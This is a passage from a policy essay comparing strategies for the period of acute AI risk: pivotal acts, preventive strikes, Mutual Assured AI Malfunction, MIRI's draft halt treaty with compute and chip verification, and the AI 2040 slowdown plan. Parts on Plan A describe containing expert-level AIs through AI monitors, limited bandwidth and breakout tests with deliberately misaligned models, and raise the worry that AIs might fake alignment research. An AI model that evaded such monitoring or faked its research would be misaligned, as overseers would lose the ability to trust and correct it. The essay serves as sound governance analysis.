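If neither side can stop the other, each does better by holding back whatever its rival does, because a second attempt adds a second chance of catastrophe. But if the winner can stop the loser, a side whose rival races does better by racing too. A credible plan for a pivotal act therefore makes a race less deadly once it has begun but gives both sides a reason to join it. In this example, both would still hold back if each trusted the other to do so. Critch feared the plan would destroy that trust.

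A state or company that wants to take control of AI development without intensifying the race has to keep its intentions secret, or have such a long lead that its rivals see no point in racing.

### Would a rival strike first?

A commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In response, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival would attack such a project before it finished. Satellites would easily spot the site, and a large share of the best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or lost control of its AI.

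Data centres above ground can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and insiders could still sabotage it, and a rival could attack it during construction or threaten something else the builder valued.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that China would strike. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop the programme, and China and the United States, both nuclear powers, seem unlikely to bomb each other's data centres over work that appears harmless. Even so, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. This is more likely if the rival's AIs are visibly improving themselves at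 great speed. A race would also worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Nuclear history offers some support for both views. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it never launched such an attack and did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. An actor can have a clear lead in a decisive weapon and still be unable or unwilling to turn it into lasting control.

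Rendall and colleagues conclude that Aschenbrenner's plan is demanding. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They warn that the United States could provoke China into a race that either country might lose, or that might lead to nuclear war or leave AI in control of both countries.

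An attack by a rival government on the leading AI project may not be probable, but some reasons to doubt it are getting weaker. A government can dismiss superintelligence as fiction only until it sees convincing evidence, and a project close to success would produce a lot of evidence. The rival would also have the least time to think by then. To survive, the project needs either defences against spies, hackers and missiles or a way to deter attacks. The United States has nuclear weapons as a deterrent, while a private company would depend on its government.

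### Seizure, retaliation and what comes later

A company that relies on its government for protection may soon lose control of its AI project. Governments are unlikely to leave a private firm in charge of the world's most powerful weapon, and US officials could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets them direct private industry, to bring AI companies into a national project. To prevent this, a company would have to hide what it had from its regulators, win firm political support, or be able to resist the state it operates in.

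If the government takes over, the act may still happen but serve other aims. The company's founders may have wanted to stop dangerous AI and then hand over power, but their successors may want military dominance, or may remove the safety staff to save time. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration aims for "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Starting the project within the government avoids a seizure, but an election could change its leadership just as thoroughly.

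After the act, other states know who did it. A state that has lost its data centres may still have nuclear weapons, and MIRI's agenda warns that even superintelligence might not be able to prevent a second strike, which is retaliation with weapons that survive a first attack. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a lead that leaves the nuclear balance intact from one that overturns it. A cyberweapon that can destroy a country's infrastructure might provide the first kind of lead. Overturning the balance would take something like sensors that reveal every submarine or a missile defence that stops every missile.

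The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, believes that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence had devised them. Even an attack that destroyed each of 200 launchers with 99% reliability, independently of the others, would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. A state or company planning an act that other states would answer with nuclear weapons would therefore have to either disarm them almost perfectly or make them an offer they prefer to fighting.

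States that give in may start again in secret, and would have more reason to do so than states that had agreed to a ban. Iraq, for example, began a larger nuclear programme after Israel bombed its reactor. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to put superintelligence within reach of small projects eventually. If they are right, the controlling actor would have to watch every country that might host such a project for as long as the danger lasts. A superintelligence might be good at this, but surveillance on that scale also needs people and equipment in those countries.

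The victors may also fall out with each other once they no longer have a common enemy to help hold them together. As Thomas Cederborg's scenarios showed, disputes within the group in charge can force a hasty decision. A single faction could also seize the whole apparatus. Aschenbrenner meant an American monopoly to prevent foreign totalitarian rule, but Rendall and colleagues point out that it could empower dictators at home. Safeguards have to be in place before the alliance splits. For example, the AI could require several institutions to approve each major order, and refuse orders from a faction that had locked out the rest. It would then have to judge who its legitimate operators were, which is much harder than recognising a banned chip.

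### How backlash raises the minimum

An act that would be enough if nobody responded may fail once others react. Each kind of backlash makes the robustness test stricter, so it can raise the minimum capability required but never lower it. The project has to survive every kind, so it needs at least enough capability for the hardest one. If it had an independent 80% chance of getting through each of five stages (a race or strike beforehand, seizure, retaliation, secret rebuilding and a split), its chance of surviving all five would be about 33%.

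The additional abilities are also the ones a cautious developer would most like to leave out, because a misaligned AI could use them against its operators. MIRI's minimal aligned AGI was meant to solve a few problems in science and engineering, with no particular skill at persuading people. An AI that has to protect the project from backlash needs to understand spies, generals and politicians and predict what they will do.

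Preparing for backlash can even bring it on. Suppose that an AI able to disable all rival data centres takes six months to build, and that rivals need nine months to discover the project and prepare an attack. The project finishes in time. Its leaders then decide that they also need a missile defence, which takes another eight months. The project now takes fourteen, and the attack comes five months before it is ready. (These figures are invented.)

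Reducing the backlash may therefore be easier than surviving it. MIRI's agenda mentions sharing the benefits of AI, guaranteeing not to attack, demonstrating what the AI can do, and convincing other governments that misaligned AI threatens them too. But a promise from an actor with unmatched power is hard to believe, because nobody could enforce it. Rivals would want some means of enforcement before they gave up their own projects, and a plan that gave them one would look much more like an agreement than a takeover.

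### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the backlash to prevent takeovers. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, states don't try to gain dominance through AI because they expect their rivals to sabotage any project that does.

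The sabotage could escalate. A state would start with espionage, then covertly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly hack data centres and their power stations, bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation between AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy. They want states to keep it stable by explaining their threats clearly, placing data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. Their model for this is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Inspections would help states avoid sabotaging ordinary AI services. AI inspectors might one day check a data centre without revealing its secrets, by reporting only whether it complied.

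In its agenda, MIRI calls a broader version of this the Threat of Sabotage scenario and considers it less dangerous than a national project in some respects. It could keep AI capabilities low without a treaty. But rivals have to detect and disable a forbidden project before it succeeds, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Laboratories must also be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing an AI model, yet open enough for foreign intelligence agencies to observe and sabotage their work.

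AI research that speeds itself up would leave rivals less time to stop a forbidden project. Hendrycks and colleagues say that even a tenfold speed-up would compress ten years of progress into one. Suppose a project would normally take two years, and rivals need two months to notice it and three more to act. They would have 19 months to spare. At ten times the speed, the project would finish less than two weeks after they noticed it, before they could act.

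It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly fear fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from research that AI merely assists. AI already helps build its successors, so companies may cross that line gradually, with no single step that seems worth risking a war over. Each side could then keep testing how far it can go before the other responds.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that MAIM works as a deterrent only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be someone "who doesn't get the word". It adds that states in such a standoff would want AIs that strongly favour their own side and police the other. Training AIs that way might encourage them to seek power, although states would probably want loyal AIs anyway.

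Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the case for deterrence after months of criticism. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. If they are right, states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and clear rules would make sabotage less likely to start a war. *Against racing to AGI* grants that an unrestrained race also increases the risk of escalation, and that deterrence would probably leave more time for technical safety work. These are good reasons to prefer organised deterrence to improvised deterrence, but they don't establish that the threats would work.

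### Does deterrence end the acute risk period?

MAIM would end the acute risk period only if it kept the danger low until a better arrangement replaced it. It is meant to deter states that want dominance, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose separate controls on chips and AI models for terrorists. A state might also rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons, without meaning to threaten anyone. MIRI's agenda points out that the United States and China could settle their military rivalry and still build a misaligned AI.

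Deterrence is also likely to be temporary, according to *Against racing to AGI*, because better hardware and algorithms keep making dangerous projects easier. Small projects are harder for rivals to detect and sabotage. Even if conditions stayed the same, a standoff with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have only about an even chance of lasting 23 years. Rendall and colleagues similarly consider nuclear deterrence almost certain to fail in the long run, however well it has worked so far.

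Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope that economic growth will ease tensions until states can develop superintelligence together, slowly and under joint supervision, with an agreement to share the benefits. They want states to tolerate a risk of losing control of close to three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. This is an unusually definite condition for ending the standoff, but nobody can yet measure the risk from a superintelligence anywhere near that precisely. They also don't explain how the rivals would agree that they had met it.

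Deterrence can therefore pass the lenient test of duration if it delays the leading projects by a few years and comes with at least a rough plan for what to do next. To pass the strict test, states would have to strengthen it as AI improved. MIRI's agenda suggests that rivals let each other monitor their projects, and that they dismantle data centres and chip factories so that a cheat would need longer to build a dangerous AI. States that did both would have most of what they need to enforce a treaty.

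## A treaty that halts AI development for decades

States that monitor each other's AI projects and cut back their own hardware are already close to a treaty. Scher and colleagues on MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty in November 2025, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It is the most detailed attempt so far to work out what would be enough to end the acute risk period without a powerful AI to enforce it. They believed the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, and they designed it to last for decades if necessary.

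### Who would run it and what it would forbid

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so each could block the other's proposals. A technical body under the council would track chips, inspect sites and update the rules. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, presents the coalition as a defensive alliance, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

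The central rule limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.

Nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it, so Scher and colleagues limit the number of operations used in training rather than limiting abilities directly. They set the limit low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as many operations as their draft would allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which name a limit. Two of those four, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep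 the Future Human*, set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

The draft also says that owners must move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to a declared site that inspectors can visit, within 120 days. Owners keep their chips and can go on running existing services such as ChatGPT. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic are meant to confirm that the chips aren't training anything forbidden. If the technical body can't get enough assurance this way, the operators must switch the chips off.

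### What fails without each part

An American halt would last only until the nearest Chinese company caught up, so China would have to join the treaty. The remaining countries would have to join too, because otherwise a developer in one of them would eventually catch up.

The draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Without that rule, companies could comply with the main limit and still keep improving their existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments can't take back downloaded copies, but they can try to stop people from making large changes to them.

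The technical body tests models from training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP because these runs give the coalition its best view of how the field is developing. Without these tests, a secret team could try out its discoveries in that range, and no one would notice that the same amount of training was producing better AIs. If the technical body finds unexpected progress, its director can tighten the limits for thirty days without waiting for the council.

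The limit of 16 chips makes the limits on training enforceable, because inspectors can't count operations on chips they don't know about. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s running at half its top speed could reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues argue against registering only new chips, even though that would be politically easier and production is growing so quickly that the old ones would soon be a small share of the total. They say the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. A hundred thousand unregistered H100s are just as useful to a secret project when the world has a billion others. Voluntary registration wouldn't work either, since China and the United States would each assume that the other side was hiding some of its chips.

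Without controls on production, new chips could be hidden after the old ones had been found. Under the draft treaty, a factory that inspectors can't monitor has to stop making AI chips. Both the United States and China must approve any sale of chipmaking machines, because a country might otherwise join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave.

### Why research would have to stop too

Suppose that all these controls work, but people go on looking for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the training needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. If a dangerous AI takes C₀ FLOP today, then after t years it takes

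C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ.

Nobody knows what C₀ is, but if it is 10²⁷, the requirement falls to 10²⁴ after about 6.3 years and to 10²² after about 10.5 years. The table shows how long the training would take on clusters of different sizes, again at half speed and ignoring limits on memory.

| Number of H100s | Today (10²⁷ FLOP) | After 6.3 years (10²⁴ FLOP) | After 10.5 years (10²² FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
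| 16 | 2,000 years | 2 years | 1 week |
| 100 | 320 years | 4 months | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 32 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 years | 1 day | 17 minutes |
| 100,000 | 4 months | 3 hours | 2 minutes |

A cluster that is harmless under the treaty today could, about a decade from now, train a dangerous AI in a week without breaking any rule. The technical body could lower the limits in the meantime, but it would eventually have to deal with home computers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so one of the better PCs could perform 10²² operations in about a year. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

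Research raises two further worries. The first is a sudden breakthrough like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the necessary training by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of ordinary progress. Another advance of that size would shorten the 6.3 years in the example to 4.5, possibly with no warning. The second is that somebody might succeed with a different approach, such as AI modelled more closely on the brain. It would probably need far fewer chips, so controls on chips would do little good.

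The draft therefore restricts research into making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improving AI chips, and spreading training over many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial robots, stays legal. Each country would have to penalise violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it.

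A ban on research ideas is harder to enforce than a ban on large computing clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent. The draft allows people to keep clusters twice that size without inspection, and Scher considers such small experiments effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips. The work also requires skills that few people have, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide.

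Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, even 10% would stretch the 6.3 years to 63. Progress probably wouldn't slow that much, since researchers often duplicate each other's work and a smaller number could concentrate on the best ideas. But even slowing it to a third of its former speed would add about twelve years. An imperfect ban on research would therefore still be worth having, unless one of the few remaining researchers makes the breakthrough.

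### Cheating in secret

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three jobs. Inspectors have to make sure that monitored chips are used within the rules, that new chips go to monitored sites, and that no large stock of existing chips stays hidden. As the limits on computing power fall, the first two jobs get somewhat harder but remain possible. Ruling out hidden stocks is the first to become impossible, and existing proposals pay less attention to it than to controlling chips whose location is known.

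A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, a program that classified data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

If someone is trying to hide AI computing sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret ones with anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Sales records narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for after more work, though intelligence agencies may know more than the public does.

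In the example, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need three years to train a dangerous AI today, which gives investigators a reasonable chance of finding it. If requirements fell for two more years, the same site would need only about four months. Satellites cannot detect clusters anywhere near as small as the 16-chip limit, so enforcement has to rely on sales records, domestic police work and informers. Scher and colleagues concede that finding clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult, and they chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

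Scher thinks informers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find secret projects. The draft promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and governments could also pay whistleblowers. An American programme that rewards people for reporting financial fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The draft also lets countries demand a challenge inspection, for which the suspected country must open a site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and the United States and China both sit on it, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, gives the suspected country no right to refuse, although no one has ever requested such an inspection. A veto would look suspicious, and both governments would go on spying on each other under the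 treaty. Even so, the gap is serious because these are the two countries most capable of building a superintelligence in secret.

Scher regards a secret data centre as the hardest problem, especially once AI can do the research itself. Until then, a secret project needs experts as well as chips. After that it needs only chips, so there would be few people left to interview or to inform on it.

The draft focuses on training because, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not seem clearly capable of advancing superintelligence research by themselves. It warns that if governments wait, they will also have to control what finished models do, which is more invasive. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI assistance already accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A treaty signed now would probably need some of the measures in Scher's catalogue, such as automatic screening of everything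 people ask an AI to do, or chips that run only approved models, though neither would affect a downloaded model on hidden chips.

### Breaking the treaty in the open

A powerful government might break the treaty openly, expelling the inspectors and training on the chips it already has. The run in the example would take about four months with 100,000 H100s and 12 days with a million. Breakout is this fast because the treaty leaves chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI. A violator without chips would first have to rebuild the supply chain.

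Scher and colleagues mention some ways to lengthen the breakout time without scrapping anything. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or move important data centres to third countries. The draft requires none of these and relies on a quick response instead. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order more monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

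If that fails, any member may take what the draft calls protective actions, which include sabotage by hackers, the seizure of chips and air strikes on data centres. These must be a last resort except in an emergency. The attacker must explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat is over. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The council reviews each attack afterwards, and other members promise not to retaliate. Members can use the same measures against countries that never joined.

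A response within hours or days is fast enough if breakout takes weeks or months, and it might well restrain a small or medium-sized state. It is much less likely to restrain the United States or China. Either could block the council's decisions, and a government that had just broken the treaty would be unlikely to keep its promise to accept air strikes without retaliating. Between these two countries, the treaty depends mainly on both continuing to believe that superintelligence would kill them too.

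A country can also leave legally, by giving 12 months' notice and then handing over or disabling its clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

The time available to respond to cheating may also shrink during the halt. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind, using invented but plausible figures. Both stop improving their AI, but their stock of computing power continues to double every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would reach the leader's frozen level in 12 months. If it resumed after one year, it would take 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The less time there is, the more monitoring it takes to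 deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

MIRI's draft offers a partial solution by letting the Executive Council limit how many chips factories make each year. If computing power stayed constant, the time to respond in Gan's model would stay constant too. The limit is optional in the draft, but judging by Gan's model, a treaty meant to last for decades would need it.

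A treaty that deters cheating may also fail to stop a government that cheats anyway. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unattractive at the start of the pause. A government that cheated anyway would get away with it 68% of the time, and Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Cutting the 68% to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring, and in the example neither country would pay for even twice as much. The exact numbers mean little, but a treaty that only makes cheating unprofitable gives weak protection against a government that is reckless or has misjudged its own interests.

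### When the halt could end

The draft treaty has no expiry date, and none of its articles contains an exit condition. Scher and colleagues suggest some in the accompanying report:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work
- strong controls against misuse and proliferation
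- a cautious AI project under global monitoring

Governments might add other conditions for ending the halt, such as a solution to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power. But the Executive Council can amend the treaty by consensus at any time, so in practice the halt ends when the United States and China both want it to. If only one of them changes its mind, the other can keep the halt in force.

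A month before the draft came out, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. Both the statement and MIRI's list rely on scientists' judgement, but only the statement gives the public a say. MIRI's list sets a higher standard of evidence, since scientists could agree on an untested theory, but they would have to do the work to produce a record of several years' success. Neither text specifies who would decide that there was a consensus, or how large a majority would be enough.

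Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None has specific criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose, and their exit provisions mostly cover how a dissatisfied country can leave. Finke also graded possible conditions for relaxing an AI treaty, and none scored high on both accuracy and ease of verification. A five-year limit is easy to verify but doesn't measure whether AI has become safe, while progress in safety research is the right thing to measure but is difficult to judge. Companies eager to resume would also do all they could to meet the letter of any condition.

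Finke's solution is to begin the restrictions immediately and spend five years working out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members still couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. This is probably easier to sign than a treaty without an end date, but it brings back the deadline that the stable period is supposed to remove. Towards the end, a government that expected the talks to fail would start preparing to race. Under MIRI's draft, the halt stays in place if members disagree, which is safer as long as the halt is working. MIRI's draft could easily add the body Finke proposes for working out the conditions.

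Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They admit that their treaty may not last long enough, and name secret state projects and countries outside the coalition as two of the threats to it. Leaders might have to choose between the risk that somebody is secretly building a superintelligence and the risk of ending the halt to build one themselves. The draft treaty has no plan for using a halt that turns out shorter than expected.

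### The main objections

A halt would have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list the lost benefits of more capable AI, the loss of the American lead, and losses for industry and financial markets. They answer that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other field, and that people could keep today's AI and develop it further for particular purposes. The first answer is strong for anyone who thinks the risk is that high. The second has become weaker as AI has improved, because the most useful models are also the ones that can help with forbidden research. Governments might have to restrict some of these models, which would take away services people already have.

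Critics also fear that governments would abuse the treaty, which requires them to concentrate AI chips in known places, monitor training and keep track of researchers. Scher acknowledges that without careful safeguards, officials could use these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The treaty's drafters reply that the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control. But only two governments have a vote under their draft, and one of them is authoritarian. Adding countries to the council would spread power, but because the council decides by consensus, each new member would also gain a veto.

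The most common objection is that governments won't agree. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will did not exist, and the chief executive of Anthropic still calls a stop infeasible. MIRI replies that political feasibility often changes suddenly, and that a near miss or a surge of public support could bring such a change. It proposes to start small, with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure communication channels, advance notice of large training runs and joint tests of verification would follow, and then the limits on AI development.

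That is a sensible order for building trust, but it takes time. The first START treaty, the source of many of the draft's inspection rules, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence without a slowdown is little more than a year away. Unless a crisis greatly speeds up the negotiations, the early steps would themselves have to slow AI development, but the ones MIRI proposes mostly involve sharing information.

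## A slowdown until 2040

A treaty could let AI improve slowly under joint supervision, with superintelligence as the intended end, rather than hold it at one level for decades. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, describes a deal of this kind and calls it Plan A. The nonprofit is best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which a race between companies leads to either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

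Plan A is a recommendation written as a story. Its authors chose this form because they think most AI policies stop seeming workable when someone tries to describe, step by step, a plausible world in which the policy works. They assume that the US government makes good decisions, but they try to let China and everyone else act in their own interests, which includes cheating. In their timeline, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

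### From the deal to superintelligence

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself, explains its stages in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI models convinces the US government that it has lost control of events. It can't slow down alone without helping China, so the president proposes joint regulation. China accepts in 2029, both because it shares the fear and because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, would have the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him.

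The two governments then take control of the chips, much as in MIRI's draft treaty. Factories may sell only to licensed customers, and existing chips go to data centres that the other government can inspect. Monitoring equipment for these sites would take one or two years to prepare. In this scenario, investigators would find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, which is optimistic compared with the roughly 95% that Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply.

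Under Plan A, unlike MIRI's draft, the governments let AI improve again from the early 2030s. They set a ceiling on capability and raise it at the same rate in both countries. The existing companies train the models and sell access to them. In the mid-2030s, everyone stops at AIs about as capable as the best human experts.

At that level, safety depends mainly on keeping the AIs contained. The data centres' connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search visitors for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries monitor every action and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers also build deliberately misaligned AIs under strict control to test whether an AI of that ability could break out. Nobody expects these measures to contain a superintelligence, so the capability limit stays at its current level.

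Billions of copies of these AIs then work on alignment. The AIs may not be fully aligned themselves, so researchers first have to get them to do honest research instead of faking it. Alexander hopes this research will eventually replace today's AIs with a more mathematical kind that people can prove things about. Meanwhile, countries and companies decide which values the aligned AIs should have.

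Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, the AIs take over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. An American president or Chinese leader would still make policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Superintelligence comes only after this. It requires an alignment method that provably works for a superintelligence, a higher standard than the one for handing over the missiles. In the story the AIs meet this standard almost at once, but Alexander thinks that if they said they needed until 2100, people should wait.

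No other proposal for a delay explains in such detail what the time is for. Its weak point is that the evidence for being "very certain" would come largely from AIs whose own alignment is in doubt. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author also granted that making AIs good at philosophy may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

### Public research and exposed data centres

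Plan A makes all research on improving AI public. As a result, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so no company or country is far enough ahead to dominate the others. Outsiders can also see which training methods look dangerous, and Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* suggests that we could then stop using them.

Other countries follow the same rules in return for access to the AIs, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth. That share could be huge. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the introduction to Kokotajlo's interview, the economy roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. Each American receives a yearly dividend that starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035.

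Growth this fast could upset the balance. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years. The governments therefore confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all sides monitor.

Under "mutually assured compute destruction", a proposal to deter countries from breaking away, each side builds its newest data centres where the other can reach and destroy them. A government that breaks the deal then loses the chips it would need to benefit from doing so. One participant in the discussion doubted that investors would welcome data centres in Mongolia under threat of Chinese bombing. But the arrangement addresses a weakness of ordinary sabotage threats, which is that nuclear powers may not dare to bomb each other's home territory. It also lengthens the breakout time, because a violator would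 have only its hidden chips left.

### Do the authors expect the deal to last?

In the story, the deal lasts until 2040. The authors are much less confident about the real world. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, they estimate a 3–15% chance that Plan A happens at all and about a 48% chance that the deal collapses or suffers serious damage within ten years.

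One reader expects the treaty to fall apart eventually, and so wants to slow AI only enough for alignment research to get ahead. That expectation is too strong for the first decade, when the chance of damage to the deal is 48%, or close to even, but it's about right for a longer halt. The ten-year figure corresponds to 6.3% a year, and at that rate a deal would have only a 4% chance of lasting fifty years undamaged.

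Alexander gives several reasons to end the slowdown within a decade or two. Arms control agreements decay, and he points out that Russia and the United States kept nuclear limits for decades before New START broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors never found could produce a dangerous AI, though the authors calculate that this would take somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would make cheating steadily harder to detect, and other dangers, such as nuclear war, would remain in the meantime.

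The plan is therefore designed to leave the world in a better position if the deal fails. Alignment research would be further along, many companies would be at the same level, and the largest data centres would be easy to destroy. But the world would also have far more chips than today, and AIs just short of superintelligence. If the deal collapsed in 2036, a government that kept control of enough data centres might need only months to build superintelligence.

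### Should governments scrap the chips instead?

One critic wanted the same political will to go into dismantling the chip industry. Governments would destroy many of the chips, factories and lithography machines, and disperse the engineers. If the deal then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and catch up, and could use that time to revive the deal. The authors' alternatives to Plan A include a long global pause, Plan S, and one author replied that the critic's version of it might be as good as Plan A or better.

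But he worried about secret projects. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips hardly matters when the world has hundreds of millions of chips, though it might be the most powerful in existence if there were no AI industry. He imagined negotiators in 2040 still arguing about how to restart AI safely while a secret team with much better algorithms was a few years from automating its research.

The critic thought that governments frightened enough to blow up their own factories wouldn't start a secret AI project, and that spies would probably find one if they did. AI chips also seem to wear out after about five years, and a secret team couldn't buy new ones. Even if the team built a superior AI, there would be few robots or computers for it to take over, whereas under Plan A there would be many.

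The critic has the better argument about the danger after a collapse. The authors have the stronger case about what people would do with the time, because they don't expect a long pause to solve alignment without help from capable AIs. The critic was counting on political change instead, and hoped that by 2126 the United States and China might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. Another participant wanted to use the time to enhance human intelligence, but the author he was debating doubted that most people could benefit within forty years, and wasn't sure that smarter people would race any less.

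### A discovery that needs few chips

Plan A controls chips much more tightly than ideas. One reader objected that researchers could discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to build a superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading their discoveries, which is almost the opposite of total transparency.

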